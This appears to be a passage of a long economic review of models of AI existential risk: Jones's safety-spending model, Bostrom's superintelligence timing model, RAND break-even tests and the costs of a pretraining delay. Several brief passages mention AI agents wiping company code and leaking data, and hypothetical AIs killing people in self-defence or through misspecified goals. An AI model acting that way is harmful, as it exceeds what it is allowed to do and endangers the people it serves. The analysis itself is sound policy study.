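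| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Curvature of utility, theta | 2 | fixed |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | fixed |
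| Value of future generations | 0 | fixed |

In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP over the decade would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5 per cent.

The solution can be checked by hand. A 40-year-old who will live another 40 years has only 30 left when the risk arrives, so Jones scales the value of life down to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. Discounting reduces this to 122. The best share then solves

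e^(6.93 · s) = 6.93 × 0.5% × 122 × (1 − s)²

where 0.5 per cent is the removable risk and 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, because each year's GDP halves that risk. At s = 0.158 both sides equal 3.0. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
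| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Optimal spending is lower when money is less effective at reducing the risk, but also when it is more effective, because a small amount then removes most of the risk. The last row includes as many future people as are alive today, with each future life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American.

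The curvature of utility has little effect here, although it largely determined the results of Jones's growth model. With log utility, baseline spending rises only from 15.8 to 18 per cent of national income. Nobody in this model is weighing their life against enormous wealth, so curvature affects only how much utility people lose by giving up money. This low sensitivity is helpful because the right value of theta, the curvature parameter, is in doubt. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies of how the VSL rises with income imply a theta of 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 that Jones uses.

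Since most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs society should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, and in 33 per cent it should spend nothing. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs in which society should spend nothing fell to 13 per cent.

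### When the answer is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. Jones reduces this to a short test, in which spending is zero if

share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here is the value, in years of GDP, of eliminating all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 per cent times 122, or about 0.6. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if each dollar were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Cases like these, where the risk is small or little can be done about it, make up the third of simulations in which the best level of spending is zero.

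### Ten years of spending at the price of one

That test should not include "years". Jones includes them because ten years of spending buy about ten times as much safety as one year, but the model leaves out that they also cost ten times as much. It measures spending as a share of the whole decade's income, but the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption. Life therefore looks ten times as valuable, relative to the cost of protecting it, as Jones's own figures imply.

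The inconsistency is clear in dollars. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers their chance of dying from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. By Jones's opening calculation, even removing the entire 1 per cent risk would be worth only $100,000. That calculation spreads the payment over the years before the danger arrives, but the model omits this step. The mistake is in the March 2025 draft and the slides for a talk that August. The published chapter's abstract keeps the main conclusion, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

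Without the extra factor of ten, the baseline fails the test for any spending, since 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3 (the exact curve gives 0.42, which also fails). Spending a year's GDP to remove half of a danger is not worthwhile if removing all of it is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that the best choice would be to spend nothing in about 85 per cent of them, or in about half if the risk can be as high as 10 per cent. The first estimate falls from 1.8 per cent to 0.18 per cent a year, which is still about $56 billion.

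Jones's large spending figures return if the risk is larger. The answer depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so multiplying the risk by ten offsets dividing the value of life by ten. With the lower value of life, the 8.3 per cent of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5 per cent therefore applies to a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent applies to a risk of 10 per cent. Those two risks are the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones and Leigh both cite. Counting one future generation also restores part of Jones's result, with spending of 4.9 per cent of GDP at the original 1 per cent risk.

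Jones chose 1 per cent to be cautious, and meant to show that even sceptics should favour heavy spending. With the units corrected, the argument works mainly for people who accept something like the survey's figures and expect the danger within a decade or so. Lashkari gives reasons to be wary of the survey. People judge small probabilities badly and are swayed by how a question is framed, and Lashkari quotes critics who think the organisers' own worries about extinction shaped the questions. Lashkari also says people may dislike not knowing the odds. If so, they might plan for the highest risk that seems plausible, which would justify more spending for any given best guess of the risk.

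### What would the money buy?

Nobody knows how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk, and the paper makes two very different assumptions about it. The rough sum uses an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones thinks is plausible as a minimum. Lashkari puts two question marks beside it. In the full model, the elasticity at the baseline solution is 0.275, more than 27 times as high. The recommended share of national income therefore rises from 1.8 to 15.8 per cent, even though the remaining risk and the value of life are both lower than in the rough sum.

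At lower levels of spending, the full model is the more pessimistic of the two. Jones's August 2025 slides describe $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". Spending that much every year for ten years would cost each American about $2,900. At $10 million per life, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worth it. In the full model it lowers the risk by only 0.011 points, so it isn't worth the cost. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.01 at every level of spending, and that spending starts at $50 million, the estimate Growiec and Prettner cite for the world in 2020. Raising it to $100 billion then lowers the risk by 0.07 points, which is easily worth the cost.

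The two assumptions differ on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. On the model's curve, the first billion dollars reduces it barely more than the hundredth, which is implausible because people normally start with the cheapest and most promising measures. The curve also means that recommended spending is usually either zero or at least 1 per cent of GDP, with fewer than 2 per cent of Jones's original simulations falling in between. A constant elasticity instead makes the earliest work look too productive, since it implies that every doubling of effort removes the same 0.7 per cent of the risk, even the step from one researcher to two. The case for spending the first tens of billions depends on early work being unusually productive, and neither version of the model provides evidence for that.

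Spending on the scale of the larger answers would also need people and projects that do not yet exist. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Lashkari points out that all investment in AI came to about 1 per cent of US GDP in 2025, so even Jones's smallest recommendation would make spending on safety about as large as all investment in AI. The United States spends a similar share, between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent, on preventing climate change, but much of that goes on things engineers already know how to build. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is uncertain but "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which is much easier to defend than any particular percentage.

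Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. In Jones's model, society can buy more safety without affecting AI's progress. But most safety measures that AI researchers have proposed would affect how companies develop AI, and some would slow them down. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that AI is too valuable for this to happen.

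If Gans is right about the method, the cost of safety is mostly lost growth, and the choice resembles the one in Jones's earlier model. The Covid comparison would also be closer, since the 4 per cent of GDP was lost activity too. Jones does not rule this out. In the August slides, he lists two possible strategies, slowing down while investing in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine, but does not estimate how well either would work.

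Gans's other argument is that people who find an AI so valuable have no reason to threaten it, so it would have no reason to kill them in self-defence. This addresses only one route to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner's AI, which leaves breathable air out of its definition of consumption, could kill people without being threatened, and so could a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Gans accepts that malicious use is a serious danger, and expects it to come before any AI that could weigh up whether to keep people alive.

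### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Jones takes the VSL from road safety and pollution. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment published in the same book, looks instead at what governments have paid to protect people from asteroids, a danger that could also kill everyone. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid to show that it could be done. Chevalier estimates that American spending on such work since 2015, generously counted, comes to $3 billion, and that it has halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the United States. Over ten years, for 340 million Americans, that is

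0.0000012 × 10 × 340 million ≈ 4,100 expected lives

at a cost of about $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

The estimate is rough, partly because about 40 per cent of the risk comes from asteroids large enough to destroy a city, which Chevalier counts as though they would kill the whole population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the usual VSL. Deflection is also a proven technology, which should make it easier to persuade a government to pay for it. If people valued protection from extinction at a tenth of Jones's figure, his baseline would recommend no spending, even with the error in the units.

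Low spending does not prove that people want little protection. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. People may care a great deal about extinction but be unable to tell whether officials are spending enough on a very unlikely event. Judging this would be harder still for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion. Chevalier also takes seriously the possibility that people regard extinction as less bad than the same number of separate deaths. Shulman and Thornley's reasoning about heirs suggests the opposite.

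Chevalier's remaining explanation is free-riding, the problem Leigh describes of countries waiting for each other to act. It was less serious during Covid, because a country that kept people at home or bought vaccines mostly protected its own citizens. European spending per head on asteroid defence is about half the American level, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier fears a worse problem for AI, which is that if the United States slowed its AI industry to reduce the risk, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might speed theirs up and cancel the benefit.

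In the interview with Gilson, Jones describes a similar problem among AI companies. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead without removing the danger, so each keeps racing, although all might be better off if everyone slowed down. The paper treats society as a single decision-maker and does not specify who would spend the money, though Jones wonders whether a tax on AI chips could raise it.

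### Later risks and earlier ones

Jones returned to the subject in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), which compares the economy to a chain with weak links. Even if AI makes some tasks almost free, the tasks that people must still do themselves limit output. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor. In the simplest version of Jones's model, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by only about 2 per cent. The large gains come once machines can do nearly everything, which may take decades. After that, growth could exceed 5 per cent a year.

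Weak links delay the gains from AI but increase the danger, because breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at writing software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones's growth model assumes that faster growth begins as soon as society switches the AI on. If the risks come first and most of the growth comes decades later, people who discount the future should accept less risk than that model suggests. The spending model is less affected, because its baseline leaves out any gains from AI and uses today's value of life.

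The AI company Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the article was already in proofs, according to the author's note reproduced in a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). Since 30 June 2026 Jones has been on leave from Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research as a paid Anthropic employee. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* confirms the leave from Stanford and places Jones at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The spending paper predates the job by more than a year, so the disclosure matters more for Jones's future work.

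## Bostrom's timing model: counting years of life instead of dollars

Jones measured the value of a life in years of consumption. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of money. Bostrom asks whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would raise or lower the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about extinction, and argued in 2003 that even a very long delay to new technology can be worthwhile if it makes humanity more likely to survive. But the 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people already alive count. Bostrom finds that, on this view, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking.

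### The 97 per cent limit

Suppose people will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, but launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. Someone who never aged and had a 0.07 per cent risk of dying each year would live an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. The figure assumes medicine that reverses ageing, but no reduction in the accidents that kill young adults today.

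In comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that the 1,400-year figure was "picked somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high. A span of 400 years would also show this, with a limit of 90 per cent. But if AI cannot stop ageing and adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 per cent. Doubling the remaining years gives 50 per cent, the same figure Jones found for doubled lifespans without discounting.

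Bostrom also counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to allow for life getting better as well as longer. If people lived 20 years longer and their lives were twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent instead of 33.

### What a year of waiting costs

In practice, the choice is usually when to launch rather than whether to. About 62 million people die each year. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 6 million would still die each year, so each year of delay would mean about 56 million more deaths, or 0.7 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

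Bostrom's timing model makes this comparison at every moment. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a risk threshold of 18.6 per cent. Risk takes eight months to fall to that level from 20 per cent, and 9.4 years from 50 per cent.

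An early launch is best when safety research is either slow or fast. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting is not worthwhile if research removes only 1 per cent of the danger each year, because too many people would die in the meantime. If it removes 90 per cent a year, a delay of 1.7 years is enough. The best delay is longest when research progresses at an intermediate rate, or when the starting risk is extreme.

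The 2.5 per cent death rate is a weak point because it implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. An average of 40 remaining years is about right, but death rates rise steeply with age, so most people alive today will die late in that period or after it. Bostrom spreads the deaths evenly to keep the algebra simple, which exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With the real death rate and some allowance for an ageing population, the formula gives a launch risk of about 7 per cent. The best delay from a starting risk of 20 per cent then grows from eight months to about ten years. In this version of the model, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is assumed to bring, so they lose nothing by waiting until their own rate begins to rise.

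### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. The delays below are his and assume research removes 10 per cent of the danger each year. The second column follows from the same formulas and applies to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
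|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years count for less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the 97 per cent limit the most. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for only 33 years today and 40 years counts for 18, which brings the limit down to 44 per cent. A billion years would also count for about 33, so the accuracy of the 1,400 figure hardly matters after discounting. How soon people get the treatment matters more. Bostrom's model gives everyone the low death rate on the day of a successful launch, although he argues elsewhere in the paper that medical advances made before then would need long trials and years to spread. If rejuvenation took 20 years to reach people,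 the 44 per cent limit would fall to 21 per cent.

If life would be better after launch, there is more reason to launch early. But even if it were infinitely good, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below 34 per cent, because people who wait a year usually survive to get the same benefit at a lower risk. Discounting favours a later launch if people expect only longer lives, because most of the gain is far in the future, but it favours an earlier launch if they expect much better lives.

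Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom's last refinement accounts for this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This is fairly mild risk aversion, since someone with this preference would accept the coin toss if winning made their remaining life 2.6 times as long. The estimates come from research on lives of ordinary length, so applying them to lives lasting centuries is a guess.

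These refinements also make the problem with the death rate less serious. With discounting, a life twice as good and a starting risk of 20 per cent, using real death rates changes the best delay from zero to about two years.

### People who cannot wait

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the undiscounted model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

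Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worse off makes the best date earlier, although he does not calculate by how much. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The old then have little to gain from longer life and the young have the most to lose, so the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

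### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far safety has improved at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects faster progress once the finished system exists, because researchers can then confine the system, probe it for failures and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios the system is five years away, and research removes 10 per cent of the danger a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, then drops to 25 per cent for a year, 10 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause would remove almost half of the danger that remained when it began.

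If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it has fallen to 12 per cent by the time the system arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 3.6 months and launch at a risk of about 8 per cent. If the planner can also speed up development, it is better to reach the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 10 per cent. Bostrom sums up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this example, speeding up development makes the launch slightly riskier but brings it forward by four years.

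Bostrom also finds that regular safety tests help. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, which is unknown at the start and could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent.

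The rates of safety progress are assumptions, as they were in Houlden's and Gan's models. If safety research did not speed up once the system existed, there would be no reason to prefer a late pause to an early one. The plan also needs someone able to pause. Bostrom thinks leaders may have more control over a pause than over the date when the capability arrives. He likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would outlast them.

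Longer pauses need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while development is on hold, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that enforcing one worldwide could require a dangerously powerful state. One commenter on LessWrong replied that many of these scenarios describe pauses that fail, which is true, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to allow for failure.

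### Children, strangers and the survival of humanity

The sharpest objections concern what the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that a count of life-years doesn't include ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Kulveit complained that in Bostrom's version a planner decides on the surgery without considering the patient's preferences.

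Bostrom replied that the analysis is meant to inform a choice, whoever makes it. He sees the person-affecting view as one element of a more plausible position, worth working out separately, and would not defend it as the whole truth. On children, he argues that concern for the young favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it does not cover the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom left for a later paper that he says he may never write.

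Another commenter, habryka, argued that this omission predetermines the answer. If only the present generation matters and only AI can save it from death, then of course it should gamble, and by the same reasoning any earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that real governments are closer to his assumption than to its opposite, since they spend far more on today's citizens than on future ones. But, as habryka replied, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

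Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. Another commenter reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to benefit them. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent safety progress a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19 to 6 per cent, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

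A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other threats to humanity that superintelligence could remove. Its method resembles Bostrom's but replaces the yearly chance of dying with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose that chance adds up to 8 per cent over a century, roughly the combined risk of nuclear and pandemic catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. With Bostrom's 10 per cent rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the planner does best to wait about 31 years and launch at a risk of 0.8 per cent. Binder found that risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept higher ones.

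In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes several of the same objections more angrily. He thinks the restriction to people alive today gives Bostrom deniability, because readers will take away a case for rushing, while Bostrom can tell anyone who objects that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, and that it never mentions consent. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not name 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but would think the question was crazy.

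The 95 per cent figure comes from the simplest timing model, and only when safety research makes no progress. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice in that case changes from launching immediately to never launching. Häggström's complaint about presentation is stronger. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, but he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "for people who care only about those now alive". He also ends with a practical maxim. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom granted that people might well quote the paper misleadingly and said that he had no talent for staying on message.

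### Killing most people so that a few live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the remaining 3 per cent living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain deaths monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, because the certain deaths leave survivors who can rebuild.

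Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent limit marks where life expectancy stops rising and does not show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same, and that the second deal produces extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the deal, but the formula includes none of them. The later models also omit them, at lower levels of risk. The commenter calculated that, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the best plan in the undiscounted timing model is to launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone, which in that model is as good as killing 32 per cent of people for certain.

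Some commenters asked why only AI should be able to lengthen life. The paper does consider other medical progress. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. But he gives no probability for this and leaves it out of his main tables. He told the commenters that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dying so that later doctors might revive them, would be a good reason to wait longer. He doubts that either will come quickly, since research on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

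### The same calculation in dollars

Pricing the years would not change the basic result. At Jones's $250,000 per year of life, 40 years are worth $10 million and 1,400 years are worth $350 million. The highest risk worth taking is still 1 − 10/350, or 97 per cent, because the price multiplies both figures and cancels out. It also cancels out of the cost of delay. At $10 million each, the 56 million lives lost in a year of waiting are worth $560 trillion, which is 0.7 per cent of the $80 quadrillion value of everyone on Earth. The share is the same when counting lives instead of dollars.

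Dollars make a difference only if AI also brings wealth, which a plain count of years ignores. In Jones's model with gamma at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Combining that with Bostrom's lifespans gives these limits for a choice between launching now and never:

| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
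|---|---|---|
| Unlimited wealth, 40 years of life | 14% | 14% |
| Today's income, 60 years of life | 33% | 15% |
| Today's income, 1,400 years of life | 97% | 44% |
| Unlimited wealth, 1,400 years of life | 98% | 52% |

Without discounting, unlimited wealth raises the limit by less than one percentage point for people who already expect 1,400 years of life. Removing that long lifespan lowers it by more than 80 points, whichever unit the analyst uses.

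Bostrom's limits therefore depend on the chance that a superintelligence that spares humanity would also cure ageing. If that chance is one in ten, and people's lives stay as they are without a cure, the 97 per cent limit falls to 77 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the limit falls from 44 per cent to 7 per cent.

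## Break-even tests: a $10 billion research programme and a six-week delay

Bostrom's timing model and Jones's spending model both need a figure for how fast safety work reduces the danger, and nobody has measured one. Break-even analysis gets round this by turning the calculation around. The analyst works out how large a reduction in risk would repay a policy's cost, and then people judge whether the policy could plausibly achieve it. If the policy costs C and the disaster would cause a loss of L, the policy breaks even when it cuts the probability of the disaster by

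C / L

Suppose a flood barrier costs $50 million and a flood would do $1 billion of damage. The barrier breaks even if it lowers the chance of a flood during its lifetime by 5 percentage points. If the town's engineers disagree about whether the true reduction is 20 points or 40, the town can build without settling the question, because both are above 5. If their estimates run from 2 points to 10, the town still has to find out whether the reduction is more than 5.

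### RAND's research programme

RAND, whose bomber study led economists to look for a value of life, has applied this method to AI. Its March 2026 study considers a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page for public debate about the study, RAND examined whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Because the assumptions cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, the case for investing need not depend on extinction. Research that made AI more reliable might repay its cost by making AI more useful.

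The following simple calculations illustrate the thresholds and are not RAND's results. They assume a programme that costs $10 billion, a VSL of $10 million and a US GDP of $31 trillion.

| What the research would affect | Value at stake | What would repay $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that kills all 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | Cutting its probability by 3 in a million |
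| A disaster that kills 3,000 people | $30 billion | Cutting its probability by 33 percentage points |
| Accidents that cost $1 billion each | $1 billion per accident | Preventing ten of them |
| AI that adds 1 per cent to GDP | $310 billion a year | Raising that gain by 3 per cent for one year |

The threshold for extinction is by far the lowest, but it is also the hardest to judge, because nobody has experience of an extinction caused by AI. Companies and insurers do have some experience of software failures and what it takes to prevent them. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction as nonsense could still accept the programme based on the last two rows.

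RAND had worked on the underlying logic a few months earlier in Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). RAND says the report considers what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) explains that he and Frelinger built their scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The damage ranges from millions of dollars to billions or more, and every scenario falls well short of a national or global catastrophe.

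Prevention lowers the chance of an incident, while mitigation and response lower the damage it does, so their break-even points depend on different unknowns. Suppose an AI failure would do $5 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of failure by 2 percentage points. A backup system that costs the same and halves the damage at least breaks even if the yearly chance of failure is 4 per cent or more. Judging the safeguard requires knowing how well it works against the causes of failure, while judging the backup requires knowing how often failures happen, whatever the cause.

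Jackson sees reason to expect frequent failures in the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with complicated interactions and little slack for correcting errors. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act without waiting for a person, to such systems. Agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson thinks that if such accidents become common enough, their combined cost could make AI's net benefit negative without any single catastrophe. A country that recovers quickly could then gain more from AI than one that adopted it first.

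This strengthens the case for backups and emergency plans, but mostly for disasters that leave people able to respond. They help against extinction only if they stop the disaster partway.

### How much a low threshold proves

If the risk of extinction from AI is 1 per cent, the programme has to remove only 3 parts in 10,000 of it to achieve a cut of 3 in a million. But if the whole risk is below 3 in a million, no research programme can remove enough. So people who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 20 per cent can agree on the programme, which narrows the argument about probabilities but doesn't end it.

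The threshold also depends on the inputs. To break even with Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the same $10 billion has to cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, roughly five times as much.

A more awkward problem is that supporters of almost any proposal can claim it would reduce the risk by 3 in a million. A hundred $10 billion programmes could each pass the test, at a total cost of $1 trillion, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer the good ones. Tiny harmful effects matter just as much. Research might, for example, make AI seem reliable enough for governments to put it in charge of weapons too soon. If that raised the risk of extinction by 3 in a million, the harm would be as large as the programme's entire cost. Supporting the programme on these grounds therefore requires confidence that its overall effect is good, and the low threshold is no evidence of that.

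Governments could at least reduce the guesswork about losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Better figures for L would make the middle rows of the table more reliable. They would help less with extinction, where people disagree mostly about the probability and what the research would achieve.

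### The price of a short delay

Slowing AI down also costs money for an uncertain reduction in risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which some in the industry credited to an open letter from more than 1,100 AI employees.

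To see how the break-even calculation works, suppose that a delay costs $100 billion. This figure is only an illustration. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, and

$100 billion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 100,000

The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 3 in 100,000. That is equivalent to each American paying $294. The calculation counts only American lives, and including anyone else would lower the threshold. The VSL is also fairly reliable here, because workers' wages reflect risks of about this size.

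A cost of $100 billion is probably much too high for one company's six-week delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the models now on sale are unaffected. The company is bearing other costs, including moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and related projects. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also announced several other measures, so we can't use the rise to estimate the cost of the delay alone. If the true cost were $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 3 in 10 million.

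### Six weeks on the calendar, two or three days in the model

The calculation leaves out how much time the delay really gains. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

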